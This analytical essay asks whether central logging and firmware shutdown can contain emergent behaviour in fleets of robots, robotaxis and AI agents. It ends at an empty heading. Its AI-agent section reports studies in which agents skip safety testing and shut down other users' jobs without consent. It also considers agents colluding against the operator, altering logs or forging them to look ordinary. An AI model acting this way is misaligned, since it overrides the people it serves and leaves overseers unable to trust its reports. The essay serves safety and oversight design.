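# Can a central server contain emergent unwanted behaviour in a network of autonomous devices by logging and firmware shutdown?

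## The proposal and the conditions it depends on

A network of autonomous devices is a group of machines or software agents, called nodes, that act without step-by-step instruction and affect one another. Examples include delivery drones, driverless taxis and home batteries that trade electricity. The company that operates the nodes often runs a central server, as robotaxi companies do. The server collects logs from the nodes and can send them new software or commands to stop.

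Interacting nodes can together behave in ways that nobody specified for any one of them, and sometimes the result is harmful. One proposal for dealing with such emergent behaviour relies on the central server. The operator logs how much processor time, memory, storage, power and network traffic each node uses, looks for signs of trouble in those logs, and then replaces the firmware of the nodes concerned or switches them off.

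The worry behind the proposal dates back to at least 2016, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* that sensors, motors and cloud servers were joining into a single world-sized machine. Schneier expected its behaviour to be unpredictable, "the result of millions of tiny goals and billions of interactions", and thought people might be able to turn off small pieces of it but not the whole. That machine has no single owner. The proposal covers an easier case, in which one company operates every node and has a shutdown switch for all of them.

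### A million robots on an ordinary day

Suppose a company operates a million small delivery robots on the pavements of several hundred cities. Each robot steers round pushchairs, brakes for dogs and picks side streets without instructions from the server. *Who will control the swarm?* (Myers, 2017) reports that Stanford researchers who want to run swarms of cars and drones from datacentres would still leave stability and near-term collision avoidance on the device, because those functions need a response in under a millisecond. The robots also deal directly with each other to pass on warnings about blocked pavements, hand over parcels and book places at shared chargers.

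Once a minute, each robot sends the server a resource log, a short record of its processor load, memory, storage, battery and network traffic. A million robots produce 1.44 billion records a day, too many for people to read, so software on the server searches them for anything unusual. Each robot also reports its firmware version.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs beneath its operating system and applications. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, it is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off. On the simplest devices, a single block of firmware contains all the software. A delivery robot would also have an operating system such as Linux running above the firmware, with navigation and booking programs on top.

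That afternoon the company's developers finish a new firmware version that corrects a faulty battery gauge. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a version should reach devices. It is a reference design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. The developers write a manifest, a small file that states which models the firmware fits, where to fetch it and where it comes in the sequence of versions. They sign the manifest with a secret cryptographic key and give it to the operator with the firmware. In this design the developers cannot start the rollout themselves.

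When the operator approves, the server notifies each robot. The robot fetches the manifest and checks its signature against a public key it already stores. It also checks that the firmware fits its model and is no older than the version it runs, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall an old version with a known security flaw. Then it downloads the firmware, which can be several megabytes on a Linux device, verifies it and stores it beside the old copy.

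At night, while the robot is on its charger, the server triggers a restart. This stops the running software and gives control to the bootloader, a small program that runs first whenever the chip resets and determines what code runs next. The bootloader verifies the new firmware a second time and starts it. If the new version is invalid, the bootloader can fall back on the old one. The robot then reports which firmware version it is running. By morning, the operator's list might show 970,000 robots up to date and 30,000 still pending because they were out of coverage, had flat batteries or were in a workshop.

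This route from server to node is the update channel, and it can carry much more than battery gauges. The operator could use it to send firmware that makes a robot park and do nothing, or a plain command to switch off. (In another version of the idea, a node stops by itself unless a keep-alive signal arrives at regular intervals.)

### Preventing, containing and repairing

Suppose chargers run short in one city on a hot afternoon. The booking program on each robot reserves a charger earlier when it predicts a queue. Early reservations lengthen the queue, so nearby robots reserve earlier still. Within an hour, thousands of robots are standing around the charging points, blocking wheelchairs and an ambulance bay, even though no single robot is faulty.

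The operator might aim for prevention, containment or repair, which discussions of off switches often fail to distinguish. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) separates these aims for computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Prevention would have required someone to foresee the problem and write a booking rule under which the queue could not cause its own growth. Containment means keeping the behaviour below a stated level of spread or harm, for example by parking robots before the crowd exceeds five thousand or the behaviour spreads to a second city. Repair means identifying the booking rule as the cause, rewriting it, testing it and installing the new version.

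Containment has a great advantage over repair because it requires much less understanding. Moore and colleagues argued that detecting a worm and describing it well enough to block it is far easier than working out which flaw it exploits and writing a patch. They estimated that designing, developing and testing a security update takes days. The Code-Red worm of July 2001 infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours, and most of those machines remained vulnerable for sixteen days. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) also separates containment from repair. It defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident, and treats removing the cause and restoring normal service as later work. A containment measure may be crude and short-lived, such as an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours.

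Stopping and repairing are especially easy to confuse in a fleet, because both can be done through the update channel. An operator can write, test and sign a "park and wait" command a year in advance, but not a fix for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. So an operator's ability to update every robot overnight is good evidence of how quickly it can install a repair once it has one, but rather weak evidence of whether it can stop a spreading behaviour the same afternoon. A successful stop also leaves the cause in place, so the queue will form again if the operator restarts the parked robots with the old booking rule.

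### Why the proposal is attractive

A robot in the charger queue has information about a few neighbours, while the operator has a million logs in one place. John Ousterhout, who led the Stanford group, made this a main argument for central control, because each device has little information about the state of the world and pooled data gives what Myers called a "big-picture view". The argument seems even stronger for emergent behaviour, which exists only at the scale of the network and so ought to be visible, if anywhere, where data from the whole network are collected.

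The operator also has an authority that defenders of the open internet never had. In 2003 Moore and colleagues dismissed the idea of a central body that would install security updates across hundreds of thousands of organisations, because the necessary trust and coordination did not exist. Both exist within one company's fleet. The robots belong to the operator or run under its contract, and they accept updates it has signed without anyone having to click "install". Moran and colleagues expect updates to such devices to work without any user involvement.

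The operator can act through firmware, which runs below the operating system. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency* notes that malicious code at this level can evade ordinary security measures, which is why attackers value it. The position also helps the operator, because a booking program that has gone wrong cannot control the bootloader, which runs before it and determines whether it starts. This is perhaps the best single reason to use firmware rather than send a request to the application.

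In the design that Moran and colleagues describe, however, the code that receives notices, reads manifests and downloads new firmware will most likely sit in the device's ordinary application software, not in the bootloader. The order to restart must therefore pass through unprotected software to reach the protected bootloader. If the unwanted behaviour has jammed or altered that software, the bootloader may be unable to help because it never receives the order.

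### Six conditions

For logging and firmware shutdown to contain an emergent behaviour, six things have to be true of the incident at hand.

1. The behaviour leaves a trace in the logs. The charger queue would, in low batteries and a burst of booking messages. A thousand robots that all choose the same narrow street might use no more processor time or power than usual.
2. Someone, or some program, recognises the trace. Low batteries on a hot day have innocent explanations too.
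3. This happens in time. Reaction time runs from the start of the behaviour to the moment a countermeasure takes effect on the nodes, and it has to be short compared with the time the behaviour takes to spread.
4. The nodes receive the order and obey it. The 30,000 robots that missed last night's update may miss this order as well.
5. Stopping does less harm than continuing, so that someone will order it. A robot that halts in a doorway is still in the doorway, and some of the parcels are medicines.
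6. The server stays in the right hands.

Whether the condition about harm is met depends partly on people. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), that whoever controls the switch may have to decide before they have all the information. In the same article, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" but doubted that companies would use one, since a shutdown loses them business and helps their competitors. Both were talking about AI systems in datacentres, but a fleet operator that would lose a day's deliveries in forty cities has the same reason to delay. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is hopeless unless the company sets policies in advance. NIST likewise says that an incident policy usually specifies which roles have the authority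 to disconnect or shut down equipment.

The server's control over every device's firmware makes the proposal attractive, but an attacker would want that control too. Moran and colleagues write that an update "is essentially authorized remote code execution", so whoever controls the channel can run any program on every node. Manufacturers can reduce this risk, as they suggest for critical infrastructure, by building devices that reject an update unless both the developer and the operator have signed it. Even in an emergency, an update would then need both signatures.

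### What a chain of six does to the odds

All six conditions must hold, which makes the proposal what engineers call a series system. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* describes the series model, in which the whole system fails as soon as one part does. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the system works is the product of the chances that each part works. A US military handbook from the Naval Sea Systems Command traces this formula, also called Lusser's law, to work on Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War.

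If each of the six conditions is 90% likely to hold, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Perfecting one of them, such as logging, raises that only to 59%. For a 90% chance of containment, each condition would need to be about 98.3% likely to hold.

The 53% figure assumes that the six conditions are independent, which real conditions are not. If each condition holds in 90% of incidents and nothing else is known, the chance that all six hold could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It is 40% if no two conditions ever fail in the same incident, because the failures then affect 60% of incidents, and 90% if the conditions always fail together.

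Failures that coincide spoil fewer incidents in total, but those incidents may be the severe ones. Suppose five incidents in six are mild, and in those each condition holds 98% of the time. The sixth is severe: the network is congested, the staff are overwhelmed, and each condition holds only half the time. Averaged over all incidents, each condition still holds 90% of the time. The operator now contains about 74% of incidents, compared with 53% if the failures were independent, but that includes 89% of the mild incidents and fewer than 2% of the severe ones. The operator would get almost no warning of this from a record built up on mild incidents.

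Something similar happened at Google on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Ventrata, whose checkout service was affected, reprints Google's own account. A policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program that checks requests to Google's cloud services. Engineers were at work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The faulty code had shipped with an off switch, a "red button", which they finished rolling out at about forty minutes. Google's engineers could still see the fault, and the switch worked, though late. But the same crash had also taken down the page where Google reports outages, so the first public notice came after about an hour, and some customers whose monitoring ran on Google Cloud got no signal at all. In some of the larger regions, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they all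 relied on, which extended recovery in one region to as much as two hours and forty minutes.

In the extreme case, an intruder who captures the server can falsify the logs, silence the alarm and withhold the stop order, so five safeguards that looked separate fail at once. In other cases, strengthening one safeguard can weaken another. An operator who sets the alarm to go off at fainter signs will catch the charger queue sooner but will also send staff more false alarms, which may make them hesitate when an alarm is real.

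A single cause can also make a backup fail along with the main system. Two independent routes for the stop order, each 90% reliable, would deliver it 99% of the time. But if both routes use the same mobile network, and the robots' own booking messages have overloaded it, the second route adds almost no reliability.

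## What counts as emergent unwanted behaviour

The robots in the charger queue block the ambulance bay because they respond to one another. None of them is faulty, and no programmer wrote a rule that sends them there. The operator therefore has to work out how many robots to stop and which ones, whereas trouble caused by one robot with a broken sensor would end once that robot was switched off.

### Weak emergence

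The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines emergence precisely enough to test cases against. The definition applies to a system with many small parts, each of which has a state, such as a robot's position, battery level and current booking. A rule called the "microdynamic" determines how those states change, usually from the states of nearby parts a moment earlier. A macrostate is a property of the whole system that consists entirely of the states of its parts, such as "five thousand robots are standing at chargers". External conditions are the starting state plus anything that reaches the system from outside, such as a hot afternoon. A macrostate is weakly emergent if it follows from the microdynamic and the external conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

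Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three were alive. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows rapidly and throws off debris. The only known way to find out whether the growth ever ends is to run the pattern, which settles down after 1,103 steps.

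Bedau means "only by simulation" literally, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* discusses Wilson's (2013) objection that such a definition describes what people can work out, not how the world is. An operator does not need to settle this dispute, because on either reading nobody can rule out emergent unwanted behaviour in a fleet by inspecting one robot's program, and a simulation covers only the external conditions that someone thought to include.

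Taken strictly, though, the definition probably excludes the charger queue, because an engineer could work out by hand how the bookings and the queue affect each other. The queue would still be a problem for the operator because it blocks the ambulance bay.

### Misbehaviour in software

A looser description fits such cases better. Jeffrey Mogul's 2006 paper *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* describes emergent behaviour as behaviour that is "not easily predictable" from that of the components. The paper focuses on unwanted emergent behaviour, and its examples include London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed more because walkers adjusted their steps to its sway.

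Steve Gomez argued in *11/3 Reviews* (2009), a set of student reviews from a course at Brown University, that emergent unwanted behaviour in software is just a bug. Ants and drivers act without a view of the whole, but a software system has an author who generally has that view, so in his account an author who fails to foresee the result has simply built a buggy system. John Rushby of SRI takes a middle position in the slides *Emergent Misbehavior*. He suggests that such failures are probably just unexpected, but that it may help to treat them as different in kind in complicated systems.

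Gomez is right that the booking rule is a design mistake, at least in hindsight. But a tester could run one robot for a year and never find it, because the mistake has no effect until many robots share the chargers. The broad definition of emergence is therefore more useful for containment. Under that definition, unspecified behaviour that arises from interaction among nodes is emergent, whether or not an engineer could have predicted it.

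### Faults, attacks and bad goals

Under this definition, a fault in one node is easy to exclude by replacing the node and seeing whether the behaviour stops. A fault that every node shares is harder to exclude because the nodes all fail together. If a million robots all have the same faulty battery gauge, their failure is not emergent, because each would have failed alone. In the Google outage of June 2025, the crash was an ordinary bug, since each copy of the program would have failed alone, but the database overload during the restart was emergent.

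An outside attack differs from emergent behaviour because someone intends the result. A worm spreads through interactions between machines, but someone designed it to do so. An attack can still trigger emergent behaviour. For example, an intruder who knows about the booking rule could start the charger queue by making a few hundred false reservations.

A badly specified goal can cause harm even with a single node. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) uses a cleaning robot to show how hard it is to state even one simple goal. Developers could specify how to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. A robot told to "clear the floor" could throw away a child's drawing without interacting with any other robot. The practical test is to run one node alone under the same instructions. If the harm remains, the goal or the program is at fault, and if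 it appears only when other nodes are present, interaction is at least part of the cause.

### Robotaxis that honked at one another

In 2024 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, rented a car park in San Francisco for its cars to use at night. Each car was programmed to sound its horn when another vehicle reversed towards it, as the German technology site heise describes in *Honking in parking lots at night*. In traffic this prevents low-speed collisions. In the car park, almost every other vehicle was also a Waymo, and cars reverse constantly to get in and out of spaces. One car reversing could set off the horns of those behind it, and any of those that then backed up could set off others. Waymo's spokesperson said the rule worked on city streets, but the company had not foreseen how much honking it would cause where the cars were parked. In Bedau's terms, the honking resulted from a change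 in the external conditions, while the rule D stayed the same.

The case meets the looser definition but not the strict one, because anyone who thinks of a yard full of reversing cars can see why it would be noisy without running a simulation.

Neighbours reported the honking. One of them, Randol White, told the Los Angeles Times (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*) that it had gone on for two weeks and that Waymo had not replied to a complaint. Waymo told the newspaper that it was aware of the honking, had identified the cause and was working on a fix. The coverage does not establish when Waymo's staff first noticed the problem, nor does it credit the fleet's monitoring with detecting it.

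Waymo's first fix did not stop the honking. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that after the update went live, a livestream by Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived nearby, still caught the cars honking at four in the morning. A Waymo director then said on the stream that all the taxis had now received an update that solved the problem. Engadget doesn't explain why the first fix failed. The update may not have reached every car, or the new rule may have missed a situation that arose in the car park, and each failure would need a different remedy. The fleet had one owner, one rule to change and a working update channel, yet repairing a harmless nuisance still took weeks. In the meantime, Waymo could have contained the problem by sending the cars to park somewhere else.

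### Routers that fall into step

Timing alone can link nodes that appear independent. Routers, the machines that direct traffic on a network, regularly send each other messages about which routes are open. Engineers expected these messages to be spread evenly over time, since each router starts its timer at a different moment. In 1988, the routers on one network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory sent these messages every 120 seconds, and within hours of a restart they were all sending them at the same time.

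*The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) shows how this can happen. In its model, a router restarts its timer only after it has processed its own message and any that arrived meanwhile. Suppose each message takes 0.11 seconds to process, and router B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds after router A's. Each router then has two messages to process, its own and the other's. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A began, so they restart their timers at the same instant. A cluster of five routers has more messages to process than a lone router, so its cycle is roughly 0.4 seconds longer. The cluster therefore sends its messages later and later relative to the next router, until their messages overlap and that router joins the cluster.

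Small random variations in the timers pull clusters apart again. Whether the traffic synchronises depends on the number of routers, and it can change abruptly. Adding a single router can turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic, so a trial with a few nodes can be entirely misleading about a fleet. Deliberately adding randomness to the timers prevents synchronisation, but the amount needed is large. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that routers at Xerox's research centre, which needed 0.3 seconds per message, would require at least a second of it. They also warned that altering a fixed timing rule to remove one case of synchronisation is likely to produce another.

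A central server can also provide the link. Computers running an early version of the Sprite operating system checked in with their file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many of the computers became synchronized in their recovery procedures, which delayed recovery substantially. A fleet whose robots all report to one server has the same structure.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

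The worst cases for an operator are those in which removing the trigger no longer helps. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for a pattern in which a feedback loop keeps a system overloaded after the trigger has gone. The paper treats the loop, not the trigger, as the root cause, as Marc Brooker (2021) noted in a review. Brooker thought the paper overstated its novelty, since control engineers and hospital planners have long known about such problems.

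The standard example is a retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30. A client without an answer resends its request every four steps. As an illustration, suppose demand jumps to 80 for two steps. The queue grows by 45 requests a step, to 90. The server can process 90 requests in less than three steps, so no client waits long enough to resend a request, and the spare capacity of 5 requests a step clears the queue in eighteen steps.

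If the same surge lasts four steps, the queue reaches 180 requests, which take the server more than five steps to process. New requests now wait longer than four steps, so clients send each one at least twice. The 30 new requests per step become 60, but the server can process only 35, so the queue grows by about 25 per step even though demand is back to normal. Once the queue passes 280, requests wait more than eight steps, clients send each one three times, and the load rises to 90 per step. About two-thirds of the server's answers then go to requests it has already answered.

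Every part of this system behaves reasonably. Clients repeat requests that seem lost, and the server takes requests in order. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the underlying fault as a cycle in which components that are each stable alone destabilise one another as they try to recover. The charger queue also has this form. Each robot books early to protect its own battery, and the crowding could easily last into a cool evening because robots are now booking early to avoid the crowd.

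Shutting down too few devices will not break such a loop. Charapko (2024), one of Bronson's co-authors, gives the example of a system with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second and a normal load of 750, which recovers from an overload only if the load falls below 500. Switching off a tenth of the clients would reduce the load only to 675, so the operator has to switch off more than a third. Farahbakhsh and colleagues observe that in incident reports only drastic measures, such as restarting the system or disabling communication, stop a failure in progress. This supports having a central off switch. They prefer gentler remedies that need preparation, such as making clients wait longer after each failed attempt or having the server handle original requests before repeats.

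Metastable failures are uncommon but serious. In a talk, Huang (2022) reported that a search of more than 600 public incident reports found 21 of them, which most often lasted four to ten hours. Repeated requests sustained more than half, and engineers' errors triggered about 45%. The related paper by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, attributes at least four of fifteen major Amazon Web Services outages in a decade to such failures.

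### Groups of AI agents

Taxis and routers follow fixed rules. An AI agent built on a large language model chooses its actions from a written description of its situation, so nobody can find its rule by reading its code. Experimenters can still run many copies together and compare the group's behaviour with that of a single copy.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game in random pairs. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent had a record of its own last five rounds but had no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

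More importantly, the groups developed a preference that the agents did not show at first. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They almost always kept a letter that had just succeeded and dropped one that had failed. But they reacted slightly differently to mixed histories of Q and M, and by the third round they chose M 56% of the time. Repeated rounds strengthened this preference until the groups favoured M. Testing the agents one at a time before they had any history would have revealed no bias.

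Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. These figures will not carry over to a fleet, because the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the choice of a letter harms nobody. But the finding that a group can acquire a preference none of its members had at the start should carry over.

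Newer models can also crowd together as the routers did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Nine of 24 groups with different numbers completed every job, and no group with a common number did. Yet an operator's request totals would have looked almost the same in these two conditions, with 158 and 160 of 216 requests going to the popular option. Randomness does not help every model, since another model, Haiku, chose the popular option whatever number it received. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found a related effect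 from an incidental input, an email subject line. Reasoning helped groups of four come closer to a target rate of participation, but it helped less when all four saw the same line.

The agents in these experiments made simple choices. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task with higher stakes. A single agent, or a team of one manager and eight programmers, had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for at least 95% of cases to be caught at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, which no program could achieve. Every agent in a team ran on the same Anthropic model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's.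 With the two weakest models, the gap was five points or less.

Conflicting goals cannot explain why the team did worse than the single agent, which had the same goals. Srinivasan and colleagues point to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers on the team kept to their own modules, tested the finished system less often, and were less likely to fix a danger when they found one. Averaged over models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points. Reviewing each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent authorised to change any part of the system.

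The evidence is weaker on the other programming task, a news recommender. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. An operator therefore cannot predict the size of the problem from a model's capability or from a team's results on a different task.

A network may also contain agents that work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often shut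 down or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at total output might have welcomed it.

More communication did not always improve results. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams booked 81% of urgent patients without direct messages and 70% with them, partly because the teams without messages still had shared patient notes. Agents that shared a food order or hotel booking often finalized it before reading messages that others had already sent. When the experimenters reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without that block.

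Both studies offer some support for central control, since a coordinator or a safety lead often closed the gap. But that central agent understood the task and made decisions about it, while a server that records processor time and can switch agents off does neither.

### Four kinds of emergent behaviour

The cases differ most, for an operator's purposes, in the trace they leave in a resource log and in how fast they develop.

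| Kind | Cases | Trace in a resource log | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local loop | Honking taxis, routers in step | Faint, or visible only in timing | Seconds for a burst of honking, hours for routers to synchronise |
| Overload cascade | Retry storm, charger queue | Strong: long queues, heavy traffic, busy processors | Tips over within a few retry intervals, then lasts for hours |
| Self-spreading behaviour | A letter that a committed minority imposes on a group | Heavy traffic if nodes must send copies, otherwise almost none | Can accelerate as more nodes take it up |
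| Coordination among capable agents | Safety checks that nobody makes, jobs stopped without consent | Often ordinary, with the evidence in messages and results | As fast as the agents work |

Coordination here includes both failures to coordinate and agents acting together against the operator's wishes, possibly even altering the logs. Computer worms fall outside the definition because they are attacks, but they are the best-measured example of how fast something can spread from node to node. A convention among AI agents can spread with much less trace than a worm, because it travels in messages the agents would have sent anyway.

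A log can even make unwanted behaviour look harmless. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In a record of processor time and network traffic, that idleness would look like a normal period of low demand.

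## What a log of resource use can reveal

Under the proposal, an operator can detect harmful behaviour only through the resource log. The log records computing, power and traffic, but usually not the harm itself, such as a blocked ambulance bay, so the operator has to infer the harm from those figures.

### Observability

Control engineers call a system observable if you can work out its internal state from its outputs, which is roughly how *Minding the Cyber-Physical Gap* defines the term. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan et al., 2022) gives the exact test for linear systems, the simplest kind. The state is a list of n numbers, x, that changes according to x′ = Ax + Bu, where A describes how the parts affect one another and Bu covers outside influences. The log is y = Cx, where C picks out what the sensors measure. The log determines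 the whole state if n of the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ are linearly independent.

Operators seldom need the whole state x. Functional observability is the weaker requirement that the log determine certain target quantities, z = Fx. It holds exactly when every row of F is a linear combination of the rows of the observability matrix.

For example, a robot that moves along a single street might have three state variables: battery charge, speed and position. In suitable units, the battery drains at a rate equal to the speed, the position changes at the same rate, and the speed stays constant. The log contains only the battery charge, so C = (1, 0, 0), CA = (0, −1, 0) and CA² = (0, 0, 0). Only two of these rows are independent, so the robot is not fully observable. Its speed is functionally observable because (0, 1, 0) is a multiple of CA, but its position is not, because no combination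 of the rows gives (0, 0, 1). The operator can work out from battery use how far the robot has travelled but not where it started, and so could tell that it had stopped but not whether it was in an ambulance bay.

For large networks, Montanari and colleagues replace most of this algebra with a drawing. An engineer draws an arrow from each variable to every variable it influences. The operator can determine a target variable from the log only if a path of arrows leads from the target to something the sensors measure. A second condition also applies, but many real networks meet it automatically. In the example, speed influences the battery, but position influences nothing in the log. On a hilly street, position would affect how fast the battery drains, so the operator could in principle locate the robot from its power use. In practice the estimate might be very inaccurate, because the drawing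 doesn't account for noise.

The operator should choose what the robots log according to the harm it wants to detect. If it worries about crowding, for example, the log needs the robots' positions. But this method requires someone to name the harm first, and with emergent behaviour nobody has done so. Harel and colleagues argue that engineers still lack adequate languages for specifying what an autonomous system should not do, or even for describing what it has been observed doing.

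### Heavy use and ordinary use

Resource logs work best for detecting unwanted behaviour that uses a lot of resources. A program stuck in a runaway loop keeps the processor near 100% while the robot stands still. If someone secretly mines cryptocurrency on the fleet, the heavy computation makes robots run hot at night, when they normally sit idle on their chargers. A robot hijacked to flood a website sends thousands of messages a second that no delivery requires. Simple limits on total use would catch all of these, though an attacker could hide the mining or flooding by slowing it down.

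Logs of resource use are much less useful when the harm lies in where a robot is or who it is dealing with. Opening the lid for a thief takes as much power as opening it for the customer. Sending photographs of front doors to a burglar may generate no more traffic than sending them to the server. If two situations leave identical logs, the server's software cannot distinguish them, however capable it is.

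Even a situation that leaves a trace may be hard to recognise. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes two strategies that security software uses to find intruders. Signature detection searches for patterns already identified as bad. It is quick and efficient but works poorly on anything new, and emergent behaviour is new more or less by definition. Anomaly detection learns what is normal and flags departures from it, so it can at least react to behaviour that nobody foresaw.

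Axelsson notes that an attacker may be able to train an anomaly detection system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A behaviour that grows slowly could have the same effect without an attacker. If robots book their chargers a few seconds earlier each day, each day's log looks much like the previous one, and the system's baseline shifts with the fleet's behaviour.

### Logs that nodes write about themselves

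The program that writes a robot's log runs on that same robot, so problems with the robot can also affect the log. If the battery gauge from the fleet's overnight update reads 60% when the battery is at 10%, the log is wrong even though nobody has tampered with it. A robot with an overloaded processor may send its record late or not at all, which looks the same from the server as a robot that has lost its signal in a tunnel. A person or program with enough control over a robot can also write false numbers that look ordinary.

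Attestation is cryptographic evidence from the hardware about which software a device is running. It can show that the logging program is the approved one, but not that the gauge measuring resource use is accurate.

The better remedy is a second measurement from another source. Montanari and colleagues applied their method to power grids, where an observer program estimates some measurements from others. The grid's operator can then detect fake data in real time by comparing each estimate with the reported value. The operator of a robot fleet can make similar checks. The charger has its own electricity meter, the mobile network counts the data each robot sends, and the robot that receives a parcel also records the handover. If a robot reports an idle processor all week while its charger supplies twice the usual energy, one of the records is wrong.

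Cross-checks miss errors that all the sources share. If a million robots have the same faulty gauge, their readings will match even though they are wrong. A cross-check also needs records from both sides of an interaction, and the operator has only one side when a robot interacts with another company's machine.

### A million logs and no common instant

Even if every log is accurate, the server doesn't have a picture of the whole fleet at any one moment, because the robots record their states at slightly different times. For example, robot P might log its cargo while carrying a parcel, then hand the parcel to robot Q, which logs its cargo a second later. The combined logs would then show two parcels. If Q instead logged before the handover and P after it, they would show none.

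*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives the same example with a token that two programs pass back and forth. A program can record only its own state and the messages it sends and receives, and without a common clock, programs cannot all record their states at exactly the same instant. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. Several photographers have to take pictures at different moments and piece them together, although the birds move between pictures.

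Their solution doesn't need a shared clock. One robot records its own state, then sends a special message called a marker to every robot it communicates with before sending them anything else. A robot that receives its first marker immediately records its own state and sends out markers in turn. It then records any messages from each neighbour that arrive before that neighbour's marker. Those messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken, so a parcel on its way from P to Q is counted exactly once.

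The assembled snapshot may not match any state the fleet was actually in, but it always describes one the fleet could have passed through while the snapshot was being taken. That is enough to detect conditions that stay true once they become true. For example, if the snapshot shows four robots at a crossing, each waiting for another to move, they are still waiting when the snapshot is finished. A snapshot can't reliably detect temporary conditions. Robots might jam a narrow street for twenty seconds and clear it between two of their once-a-minute records.

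This is fairly good news for containment, because many of the worst emergent failures are long-lasting. A retry storm or a charger queue persists for hours, so a rough picture of the fleet is enough. The marker method also assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent, that none are lost, and that every robot takes part. A fleet on a mobile network would not meet these assumptions without extra work.

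Many operators would skip the markers and rely on clocks, which internet time services keep roughly synchronized. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail. Suppose one process uses a shared resource from time 45 to 50 and another uses it from 55 to 60, each by its own clock. If the clocks may differ by more than five units, the logs cannot show whether the two processes used the resource at the same time. A message from the first process to the second at time 51 would settle the order, whatever the clocks read.

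*Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) shows that the errors can go in either direction. Monitoring software that trusts imperfect clocks misses events that coincided, while software that ignores clocks and relies only on the order of messages flags coincidences that never happened. Suppose each of fifty nodes briefly meets some condition about once a second, and software that ignores clocks raises an alarm whenever all fifty could have met it together. By the paper's formula, about 8% of these alarms are right if "together" means within three seconds, and about 89% if it means within six. With more nodes, this change becomes relatively more abrupt, so a small mistake about clock accuracy can make a reliable alarm nearly useless.

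### Conditions that span many nodes

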